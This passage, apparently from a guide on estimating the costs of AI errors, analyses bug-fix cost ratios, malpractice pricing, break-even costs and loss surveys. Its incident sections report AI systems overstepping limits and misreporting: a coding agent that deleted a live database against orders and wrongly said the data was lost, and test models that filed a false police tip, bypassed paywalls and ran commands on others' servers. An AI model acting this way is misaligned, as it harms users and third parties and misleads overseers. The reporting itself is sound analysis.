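| Contracts | The sum two parties agreed in advance for a failure | Any loss above the agreed sum |
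| Willingness to pay | What a buyer would give up to avoid the error | Losses the buyer does not bear |

Repair records are the most solid source, but they often don't exist. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Capers Jones calls finding and fixing bugs the largest single expense in the history of software, and says that most companies do not measure what repairs cost. A firm that keeps the shared repair list described earlier will have better data than most after a few months.

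Claims include dates and amounts, and somebody has usually disputed them, so they are hard to inflate without anyone noticing. But they cover a small and unrepresentative share of errors, because people with large losses and good lawyers claim more often. Contract terms are available before anything goes wrong. But a supplier with a strong bargaining position can cap its liability at a year's fees, and that cap limits what the supplier can lose under the contract without measuring what its customer can lose.

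Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error in terms of willingness to pay, which covers things the other sources miss, such as embarrassment. Managers tend to guess when asked for a number, so it is better to look at what the firm already pays to catch errors. If it spends $60 on a second reading of every contract, and the second reader finds a serious error in 2% of them, the firm is behaving as if a serious error costs it at least $60 ÷ 0.02, or $3,000. This inference fails if the firm pays for the second reading out of habit or because a client insists on it.

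Analysts should check these sources for overlap before adding them together. A manager who would pay $3,000 to avoid an error has presumably already included the refund and the repair work in that figure, so adding the average refund would count the refund twice.

### The bug that costs 100 times more

A firm that lacks unit costs can start from a figure it does know, such as the time a mistake takes to fix in-house, and multiply it by a ratio. The best-known ratio comes from software engineering, where programmers have long been taught that a bug costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than during design.

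Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* puts the relative cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and between 60 and 100 after release. Pressman cites "Implementing Software Inspections", a set of 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who has written a book about poorly supported claims in software engineering, looked for the research behind these numbers. He learned that the Institute was a training unit for IBM's staff, but found no underlying study. Hillel Wayne concludes from this search, in *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021), that the study does not exist. An instructor may have copied the ratios from a real project, but that project would date from 1981 or earlier, and nobody has produced its data.

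Later writers stopped citing Pressman and credited the numbers to an IBM study. Bossavit also traced a garbled sentence that dozens of web pages and several academic papers had copied. According to that sentence, an error found after release costs four to five times as much as one found in design, and up to 100 times as much as one found in maintenance. Maintenance happens after release, so the second comparison makes no sense.

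The claim has a second source, which is based on real data. Barry Boehm, a software engineer who pioneered the study of software costs, first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* included a chart that combined figures from IBM, the defence contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. It showed roughly a hundredfold rise for large projects and a much smaller one for small projects. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) reports that the highest ratio he had seen in print was 50 to 200 times, for mistakes in the requirements (the description of what the software should do) that reached users. That ratio came from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

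Boehm later softened the claim. In their 2001 list, he and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and explained that they added "often" because the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good design can cut the ratio substantially even for large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small parts of the program. If a firm multiplies its in-house cost by one of these ratios, a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix in-house at $60 an hour would cost $1,000 as an escaped error at 100 to 1, and $50 at 5 to 1.

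### What 171 projects showed

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence for the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve, then tested it on newer data. Nearly every citation they followed led to Boehm's 1981 book or to his related work. They found only nine sources based on real projects, and the original data for most of these was no longer available. A 2004 report on NASA projects had supported the claim with a table of nine references that it called studies. Menzies and colleagues found that one of these references, Boehm's book, contained real project data on the question, and that four were fictitious examples.

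Their own data came from 171 software projects that finished between 2006 and 2014, mostly in the US and Mexico. The typical project had six people and lasted two months. Developers logged each defect, the phase in which somebody introduced it, the phase in which somebody removed it, and the minutes they spent working. To get the time per defect, the researchers divided all the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the result includes the search for the defect and the check that the fix worked. These are some of the median times, in minutes:

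| Mistake made in | Fixed in a review of the same phase | Fixed in unit testing | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

(Unit testing covers one component at a time, integration testing covers components working together, and system testing covers the whole program.)

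The differences within each row were not statistically significant. The only significant rise in the data was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix when a requirements review found them and 24 minutes in unit testing. The slowest tenth of fixes for requirements mistakes followed a similar pattern, taking at least 42 minutes in an early review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

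These results don't rule out a small cost of delay. Most of the medians rise a little, some cells of the table may contain as few as 30 defects, fix times varied enormously, and the statistical test was designed to ignore small effects. But a hundredfold rise would have turned 13 minutes into nearly 22 hours, a difference any test would have detected.

For anyone interested in escaped errors, the study has a larger gap because its data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies reported steep rises well before delivery, with requirements mistakes costing 40 times as much by acceptance testing, the final trial with users, so a steep curve should have appeared in their data too. That is a fair reply to the older studies, but it leaves the cost of fixing a released product unmeasured. The projects also all used the Team Software Process, whose careful planning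 and frequent inspections may keep late fixes cheap. The Software Engineering Institute developed that method and employed two of the four researchers. Nobody recorded how severe each defect was.

Other evidence suggests that the cost of fixing a mistake rises only gradually the later it is found. Derek Jones's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* plots about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and finds that fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it. On that curve, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. Wayne tentatively thinks that some late bugs cost more. He cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or longer were problems such as features interfering with one another, which are easier to catch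 in design than in code.

Perry's finding also suggests a reason late bugs could look expensive even if waiting adds nothing to the cost. Easy bugs get caught early, so the bugs found after release may take longer to fix on average because they were always harder. Finding them sooner would then save less than the ratio implies. The same reasoning applies to errors in AI-assisted work that get past a careful reviewer.

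Wilson (2021) writes in a review, also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, that he taught the steep curve for over twenty years before he accepted the result. He then checked the four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned, and all of them taught the steep curve.

### A defence of the old ratio

In *Why I don't Myth the Old Days*, Kevin Wall (2023) argues that the ratio was probably about right for the worst cases when Pressman published it. Wall worked at Bell Labs in the early 1980s on a system that recorded long-distance telephone charges. New versions shipped every two years on magnetic tape, often by special courier. Twenty or more developers might share one computer, and engineers often wrote emergency patches as raw numeric codes directly into the finished program. For complicated patches, managers sometimes put several engineers on a plane with the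 tape.

He remembers one bug that made a pair of computers crash each other and restart endlessly. Each crash could destroy up to two hours of billing records. He finds a factor of 100 believable once travel, labour and lost revenue are included.

Wall's account explains how a very high ratio could arise, which the course notes never did. But it is one person's recollection after about forty years, and he says he knows nothing about how IBM worked. He vaguely remembers an internal Bell Labs memorandum from the mid-1980s that gave a factor of 20. His argument covers the worst cases from a time when every fix had to be physically delivered, so it doesn't support applying the ratio to the average bug in software that updates itself overnight. Wall blames Pressman only for never updating the figures, and is harsher on the companies that still use them in marketing.

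### Repair effort is not the users' loss

Wall's total includes lost billing revenue, while Menzies and colleagues counted only developers' time. People arguing over the ratio often confuse these two quantities, and an estimate of error costs has to keep them separate.

Correcting the two wrong figures in the analyst's one-page brief takes a few minutes, whether on the day it is written or a year later. But if a client has meanwhile used the figures to bid for a company, the loss comes from the bid. Catching an error before anyone relies on it is therefore worth a great deal, even if fixing it later would take no longer. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that small errors can do enormous damage and give the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft.

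Boehm and Basili count the cost of repairing defects separately from the losses defects cause in operation. For an ordinary commercial system such as billing software, they describe the operating losses as roughly equal to the whole cost of developing and maintaining the software. These losses include lost worker time, lost sales, extra customer service, lawsuits and customers who don't come back. Repair is only part of development and maintenance, so for software like this a cost per error based only on repair hours would miss more than half of the loss. They present the equality as a typical case and don't show the data behind it, so it is a rough guide at best. The distinction also matters for the 2002 NIST study's cost per bug, which a later section analyzes.

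For AI-assisted work, a firm should estimate repair time from its own repair list. It should separately estimate the loss from people using a document that contains errors, starting with what they do with the document. The firm can't use a ratio from software engineering to estimate that loss.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

One of the few worked examples of a unit cost for an AI error is Zellinger and Thomson's price for a wrong medical diagnosis. They start from malpractice lawsuits. The price of an error is then the average payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. Nobody records that chance directly, so they work it out with Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing a conditional probability:

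*Chance that an error leads to a lawsuit = share of lawsuits that involve a real error × lawsuits per diagnosis ÷ errors per diagnosis*

They take the inputs from published research and round them heavily:

- The average payout is $500,000, rounded up from $485,348.
- Two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error.
- There is one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim in any year, or about one claim every 13.5 years, and at three diagnoses an hour makes around 100,000 diagnoses in that time.
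- One diagnosis in 100 is wrong. This is their adjustment of an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year.

The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, and the price of an error is

*$500,000 × 2/3 × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = $333*

In the same passage, they also put the price at about $1,000, without explaining the difference. An error rate of one diagnosis in 300 would give $1,000, but they don't use that rate. The discrepancy doesn't matter for choosing between models, as they do, because both prices are far above the thresholds at which reasoning models became the better choice. But multiplying the wrong price by a hospital's yearly number of errors would give a total three times too large or too small.

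The misdiagnosis rate is the input that matters most and the least certain one. If one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, the price per error falls to $67, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, it rises to $3,333. A higher error rate lowers the price because the method spreads a fixed number of lawsuits over more errors. The $485,348 payout may also be too high. If it is an average over only those claims that ended in a payment, the formula should also multiply by the share of claims that did.

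The larger limitation is that the $333 includes the cost of the lawsuit but not the harm to the patient. Of every 1,500 wrong diagnoses, 1,499 add nothing to the price, however ill the patients became. If one wrong diagnosis in 50 delays treatment and costs the patient $40,000 in extra care and lost earnings, the harm averages $800 per error, whether or not anybody sues. A regulator would count the $800 and the legal fees but leave out the payout, because it is a transfer from the doctor's insurer to the patient.

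A law that halved malpractice payouts would halve the $333 without reducing harm to patients. Zellinger and Thomson mention that new legislation might raise the price by changing the expected payout, which is consistent with their use of private cost. Even as a private cost, the figure is based on the assumption that patients sue over an assistant's errors as often as over a doctor's, and that courts award as much.

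When a price is this uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices to see whether the best choice changes, and often it does not.

### The break-even error cost

The break-even error cost takes that idea further, because it needs no price at all. It is the cost per error at which the extra errors an assistant lets through exactly use up the time it saves:

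*Break-even error cost = time saved per task ÷ excess error rate*

If an escaped error takes up *c* minutes of somebody's time, the assistant's net saving per task is the time it saves minus the excess error rate times *c*. The break-even cost is the value of *c* that makes the net saving zero. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. The break-even cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to put right. Health economists have long used the same kind of ratio to compare treatments, with money in place of minutes and health outcomes in place of errors.

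Both inputs should come from a randomized trial with a blind audit, with time measured from the start of the task to hand-over. The signs of the inputs affect how to read the result. A tool that saves time and reduces errors has no break-even cost, because it is worth using whatever an error costs, while one that takes longer and adds errors is never worth using. If a tool takes six minutes longer per task but prevents two errors per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 300 minutes, and the tool is worth using only if an error costs more than that.

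Few published trials report the data needed for the formula. Lijo could calculate a break-even cost for only one of the studies he reviewed, because the others with a trade-off between time and quality did not report quality as an error rate.

### The consultants' trial

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, on a task designed so that the model would struggle. The result doesn't measure how often current models err.

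In this part of the experiment, 373 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of sales data that looked complete and a file of interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, and anyone who pasted everything into GPT-4 was likely to get the wrong brand. Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts.

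| Group | Correct | Minutes taken | Minutes saved | Extra errors per 100 tasks | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | | | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60.0% | 26.2 | 11.5 | 24.5 | 47 minutes |

For the trained group, GPT-4 saved about 47 minutes per extra error (11.5 ÷ 0.245), worth $47 at $60 an hour. Using it on this task was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in 47 minutes, about a quarter longer than the whole task took by hand. A company that invests in the wrong brand will lose far more than $47, which is enough to reject the tool for this job without a careful estimate of the unit cost. Lijo also doubts that many clients would agree to those terms.

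The trial's standard errors imply a range of very roughly 27 to 80 minutes around the 47-minute estimate, if the uncertainties in time and accuracy are independent. The conclusion is the same at either end of that range.

The trial also suggests that the extra errors were unusually costly. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness on a ten-point scale. The trained group averaged 7.3 and the group without AI 5.9, and the trained group was also ahead among consultants whose answer was wrong. A well-argued wrong recommendation is harder for a client to catch, so it probably causes a larger loss on average than a clumsy one. The break-even formula assumes that both cause the same loss.

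In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants did up to 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with the model got through the questions about 25% faster, and graders rated their work clearly better. This half has no break-even cost because the consultants with GPT-4 saved time without losing quality. A break-even figure should always be reported with its task, since the same model was well worth having for one job and a liability for the other, even within one firm and one experiment.

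### When a break-even figure is better than a guess

A break-even cost is the better choice when an analyst has measured times and error rates but would have to invent the unit cost. Readers can compare it with what errors cost them, so departments with very different stakes can use the same trial. The method works best when the break-even cost is far from any plausible unit cost. If a tool saves time overall unless the average error takes more than 600 minutes to sort out, and the firm's errors typically take an hour, the analyst doesn't need to know whether the true average is 50 minutes or 90.

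Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers can serve as a check on the method, because the reviewers' instructions set the cost of an escaped error at 600 minutes. For the reviewers who were given a falsely low error rate, the break-even cost comes to only about 95 minutes.

The break-even cost is of little use when the excess error rate is close to zero. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant saves 18 minutes per task and adds one error per hundred tasks, with an interval from two fewer to four more. The break-even cost is 1,800 minutes per error at the central estimate and 450 at four extra errors per hundred. If the assistant reduces errors, there is no break-even cost. The analyst should report that range or say that the trial was too small to determine the break-even cost.

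A single break-even cost also lumps all errors together. If the firm has good estimates of what minor errors cost, it can subtract those costs first and solve for the serious errors. Suppose the same 18-minute saving comes with five extra minor errors per hundred tasks, at ten minutes each, and three extra serious ones. The minor errors use up half a minute per task, and dividing the remaining 17.5 minutes by 0.03 gives a break-even cost of 583 minutes for a serious error. The firm then has to debate only the cost it doesn't know. It can also subtract the assistant's subscription fee, which the basic formula leaves out, from the value of the time saved before dividing.

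Some decisions need an actual price. An insurer can't set a premium from a break-even cost, and a finance department that wants next year's expected loss needs a total. In those cases the analyst has to go back to the defect-cost model, use the best unit costs available and publish a low and a high value for each. If a unit cost is a guess, the analyst should say so beside the total, which will otherwise look as well measured as the error rates behind it.

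## Counting incidents and rare large losses

Audits usually miss the rare errors that cost the most, so an analyst has to collect those cases and price them one at a time. This is incident accounting, and it takes six steps:

1. Set a threshold, such as $10,000 in losses to all parties together. Smaller errors stay in the defect-cost model, so no error enters the estimate twice.
2. Collect the cases. Complaints, refunds, outage logs, lawyers' letters and notices to insurers each contain some that the others lack. The analyst notes when each error happened and when somebody noticed it.
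3. Establish the cause, which means asking whether the assistant made the error and whether the loss would have happened anyway.
4. List the cost items, and beside each one the party that bore it.
5. Remove double entries, such as a repair bill and the insurance payment that covered it. Transfers come out as well if the estimate is of social cost.
6. Correct for cases that nobody reported.

Court rulings and government contracts give amounts for a handful of cases, but few of those amounts are what the error cost.

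### Fines for invented citations

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, after they filed a brief for the passenger that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The fine was a transfer to the court, and the judge chose the amount to deter other lawyers. Because of the error, the airline's lawyers spent time looking for the invented decisions and the judge spent time on a hearing and a long ruling, but nobody published how many hours this took.

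The value of the passenger's claim isn't part of the cost of the error. The judge dismissed the claim the same day because the passenger had sued too late, and he would have had to dismiss it even if every citation had been real.

An order to pay the other side's costs is better evidence. In 2025, in the California insurance dispute Lacey v. State Farm, a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay the other side $31,100 after they filed a brief containing false citations from AI tools. The payment is still a transfer, but it reimburses work somebody had to do, so it is at least a rough measure of the resources the error used up.

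### The Air Canada ruling

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy page ruled out applying after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

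The damages are the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt could have applied before flying and paid the lower fares, so the damages cost Air Canada nothing compared with a correct answer. The error cost the airline C$161.14 in interest and fees, plus the hours its staff spent on months of emails and on defending the claim. Moffatt and the tribunal lost hours too. If everyone's time came to 40 hours at C$60 an hour, that time would be worth C$2,400, about three times the award.

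The ruling contains arithmetic errors. The tribunal says that Moffatt paid C$1,630.36, but the two tickets it lists, at C$794.98 and C$845.38, add up to C$1,640.36. It also makes a C$10 addition error in calculating the outbound bereavement fare. The damages should have been C$670.88. The C$20 difference matters little here, but analysts should re-add the items even when the source is a court.

It is also unclear whether this case belongs on a list of language-model errors. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been an older system that returned scripted answers.

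### Deloitte's refund

Paoli (2025) reported that a review Deloitte wrote for the Australian government cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted an invented passage from a federal court judgment. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 (about US$63,000), or 22% of the contract price of about A$440,000.

The refund is a transfer, so it doesn't measure the resources that the errors used up. Those depend on how much of the review was sound, which people disputed. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a spokesman for the department that commissioned the review says that its substance stands and its recommendations have not changed. If he is right, the cost is the time spent finding the errors and correcting the document. A critic in the same article says that nobody can trust the recommendations because an AI did the core analysis. If the critic is right, Deloitte's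 staff and the department's officials wasted most of their work on the review, and the cost could approach the full A$440,000. The refund lies between these two values because two parties settled on it, and it doesn't show which is right.

The department declined to say whether it thought Deloitte's use of AI had caused the errors, so an analyst who includes the case has to judge the cause without the department's view.

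### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit promised him a refund.

There is no published cost for this incident. Pricing the records would overstate the loss, because Lemkin got them back. The loss consists of his time, the time of Replit's engineers, and any business he lost for good while the system was down, which excludes sales that customers only postponed. If the data had been gone, the cost would have been the price of collecting it again or the value of having it, whichever was lower, since he could have chosen not to rebuild the database.

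### A false tip to the police

Some incidents do almost no direct damage but still cost a lot. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test on 18 July in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the test, when Anthropic told them.

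Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and similar cases, in which models submitted sensitive forms, got around paywalls or exploited a flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it had to search its records for them, notify every government agency involved and brief the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police had to search their tip records and answer the press. Nobody has published how many hours this work took. If it took 300 hours at $100 an hour, the response cost $30,000, and the cases together would pass a $10,000 threshold even with no direct damage.

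It is harder to decide how much of the later safety work to charge to an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. A safeguard like that protects against incidents for years, so an analyst should record it as a prevention cost and spread it over the period it is in use. Charging it all to the incident that prompted it would greatly overstate the cost of one false tip.

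This case also cost little by luck, because the spam filter stopped the tip. A detective who received it could have spent days on it and might have contacted the victim's family. The list should include near misses like this, with a direct damage of zero, because it also has to show how often such errors happen. If a filter stops nine out of ten false tips, we should expect about one to get through for every nine near misses.

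### What the public lists contain

A firm that has had no serious incident can look at other people's. There are several public collections, and each admits cases in its own way:

| Source | How a case gets in | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit published reports and editors review them | Anything that never became public, and usually the amount lost |
| OECD's incident monitor | Software picks out news stories | The same, and corrections that come after the news |
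| Lists of court decisions | A judge notices invented material and writes about it | Citations nobody checked, and disputes that settled |
| Insurance claims | A policyholder claims for a covered loss | Losses below the deductible, excluded losses, and most details, which stay confidential |
| Company disclosures | A company searches its own records and publishes the result | Companies that don't search |

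The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has recorded more than 1,000 incidents since it opened in 2020. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions about invented citations and similar material, which has also passed 1,000. These counts are not error rates, because one entry may be a single wrong answer and another a fault that affected thousands of customers, and nobody knows how many answers or briefs caused no trouble. The counts also grow when more people use AI and when journalists become more interested, so a doubling in a year doesn't necessarily mean that assistants have become less reliable.

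Lawyers probably stand out in these lists because the opposing lawyer's job includes looking up every citation, not because of how well AI does legal work. Few people look up the references in a market report or a grant application, so errors there are less likely to be listed.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has broader coverage but less human checking. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is AI-generated, and the page carries a disclaimer that the information does not represent the organization's official views. According to the entry, dated 1 September, misconfigured tests let Claude models get into the systems of three organizations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January.

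Insurance claims should provide the best data, since insurers pay only after somebody has documented a loss, but it takes years to collect enough claims to be useful. In 2010, long after cybercrime had become a business problem, an executive of the insurer Chubb said that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data" on it. AI is at an earlier stage, and some of the evidence may never accumulate. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Where insurers adopt them, claims will fall even if losses don't. Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI failures, but the firms that buy it are unlikely to be typical. The existence and price of an exclusion are evidence that insurers are worried or uncertain, not that they have paid out.

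### Cases that nobody reported

Anthropic's fourth incident also shows how much a count depends on the search. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first count had missed one of the four, even though the company had complete logs and a strong reason to look. A firm that relies on staff to admit errors will miss a larger share.

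The two-reviewer method from the section on audits also works here. Suppose the legal department knows of 12 incidents, the IT department knows of 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The lists contain 16 different incidents between them, so about four are on neither list. Two public databases that both draw on the press are not independent, so an estimate based on them will be far too low.

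The correction for unknown incidents should apply to the number of incidents, not directly to the money. If 16 known incidents cost $2 million and an estimated four are unknown, raising the total by a quarter to $2.5 million assumes that the unknown ones cost as much on average as the known ones. A million-dollar loss is hard to hide, so the unknown ones were probably smaller. Repeating the calculation within size classes is better, although the top class will rarely have enough cases. When it doesn't, an analyst can say that the list of large losses is probably complete, and explain why.

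### When one answer decides the total

Surveys can capture losses that never reached a newspaper, but they work badly when a few firms have most of the losses. Suppose 1,000 firms answer a survey, 999 report no loss, and one reports $50 million. The average is $50,000 per firm, and scaling it to a country with a million firms gives $50 billion, all of it based on one person's answer. If that person meant $5 million and typed an extra zero, the national estimate is $45 billion too high.

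A survey can be just as wrong when everyone answers truthfully. Suppose one firm in 10,000 really does lose $500 million. A million firms would then have 100 such losses, worth $50 billion in total. A random survey of 1,000 firms has about a 90% chance of including none of the 100, in which case the estimated national loss is zero. If the survey includes one, the estimate is $500 billion. The estimates from many such surveys would average about $50 billion, but each one would be far too low or far too high.

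This has already happened in cybercrime research. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined the surveys behind the loss figures then in circulation. These surveys usually question consumers, a much larger population than in the example above, so a smaller answer can distort the estimate as much. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling to 200 million people adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, researchers threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion.

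Florêncio and Herley found that respondents' mistakes in cybercrime surveys do not cancel out. Nobody can report a loss below zero, but answers have no upper limit, so one tenfold exaggeration outweighs many small understatements. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If they are five times as likely, a survey of a rare crime overstates the share of victims about fivefold. Most respondents have no loss to report, so the estimates rest on few answers. One survey reached 4,000 people, but by their calculation its phishing results rested on three. They concluded that the surveys they examined deserve no trust.

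Their claim that the error is always upward is slightly too strong. It holds for false answers, but even when all the answers are true, a survey that happens to miss the largest losses gives an estimate that is too low, as in the example of the 100 firms.

Florêncio and Herley recommend a simple check, dividing the average loss by the median (the loss of the firm or person in the middle). The higher the ratio, the more the total depends on a few large answers. A 2007 phishing survey had an average loss of $857 and a median of $200, and complaints to an American internet crime centre had an average of $5,580 and a median of $575, a ratio of nearly 10. Florêncio and Herley give 4.12 as the ratio for American household wealth, and say that a survey with a higher ratio needs an impractically large sample. That number seems to be a mistake. In the formula they use for wealth, 4.12 is the average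 divided by the *smallest* value, and the average divided by the median is about 2.4, so the threshold should be lower.

They also advise discarding any estimate published without its median or some other measure of concentration. When a few cases make up much of a total, the usual remedy is to sample the largest cases separately. The Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth took 3,824 households at random and added 438 from two very rich groups. For AI errors, the equivalent is to survey ordinary firms about losses below the threshold and count the losses above it one by one.

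### The EY survey

The most prominent survey of companies' losses from AI going wrong is by the accounting firm EY. EY (2025) questioned 975 senior executives online, all with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It reports that 99% of the companies had lost money from "AI-related risks", that 64% had lost more than $1 million, and that the average loss among those affected was "conservatively estimated" at $4.4 million. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the total for the sample at $4.3 billion. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gives $4.4 billion, perhaps because someone confused the total with the average.

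The survey avoids one of the problems that Florêncio and Herley describe. Nearly every respondent reported a loss, so the sample does not shrink to a handful of victims. Concentration is harder to judge because EY doesn't publish the median in either document. It must be above $1 million, since 64% of companies lost more than that, and so the ratio of average to median is below 4.4. But two very different sets of answers would fit everything EY published:

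| | Losses spread out | Losses concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 341 companies that lost up to $1 million | $0.5 million each | $0.5 million each |
| Most of the 624 that lost more | $6.5 million each | 588 at $1.1 million each |
| The remainder | None | 36 at $95 million each |
| Average among companies with a loss | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Median | $6.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Share of the total from the top 36 | 6% | 81% |

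Both columns are invented, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. In the right-hand column, 36 unverified answers would account for four-fifths of the result. One more table in EY's report would show which column is closer to the truth. A single large loss can shift the survey's national results more because they use fewer companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports an average of $3.9 million (£2.9 million) from 100 British firms. One British firm with a loss of $50 million would account for $0.5 million of that, or 13%.

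A more serious problem is that the survey did not ask about errors. The risks that companies most often said had hurt them were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to their sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). The British results list high energy use and poor-quality training data. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?*, an article for finance directors, includes money spent on pilot projects that never grew among its examples of losses. Only biased outputs are clearly errors in what an AI produced, and a company can lose money in the other ways without its assistant making a mistake. EY doesn't publish the amounts by type of risk, so readers can't separate out the share that errors caused. The article also gives a higher average, $4.9 million, without saying how many companies it covers or where they are, so the difference from $4.4 million doesn't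 show that losses rose.

The executives may also not have known what AI failures cost their companies. A chief marketing officer is unlikely to have a ledger of these losses. In EY's own quiz, only 12% of respondents could match five AI risks to the right controls. This is a reason to doubt their loss estimates, though EY takes it as proof that executives need training. EY also sells risk-management products and advice.

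The survey is decent evidence that executives at very large companies associate AI with substantial costs, but it cannot support an estimate for a country. Multiplying $4.4 million by a million firms would give $4.4 trillion, mostly from businesses too small to lose $4.4 million.

### Alphabet's $100 billion

Lists of expensive AI mistakes often begin with a much larger sum than any of these, the roughly $100 billion in market value that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost on 8 February 2023. Its shares fell by about 7.7% that day, when the press reported a mistake in a demonstration of Google's new chatbot, Bard, published that month. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004.

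A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. A fall in the price does not itself reduce output or create extra work. Most of Alphabet's shareholders sold nothing that day. Those who did sell got less than they would have the day before, and the buyers paid that much less. Within about three months the share price was back above its earlier level, but people who count the $100 billion fall as a cost of AI don't count the recovery as a benefit.

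A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a fall can signal real losses to come. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors feared that Google would lose customers to it. But profits that move from Alphabet to Microsoft are a transfer between shareholders. The social cost would be only the net loss, for instance if people ended up with a worse search engine. Investors may also have taken the error as evidence that Google was behind in AI. If it was, the error revealed a weakness that existed before the demonstration.

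It is unclear how much of the fall the error caused. Analysts usually separate a company's own news from general market movements with an event study, which subtracts the change expected from the market's movement. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7% that day. If Alphabet would otherwise have moved with the index, that explains over a fifth of the drop. An event study cannot separate the error's effect on the remainder from that of Google's presentation about AI in search, which was held the same day and also disappointed investors.

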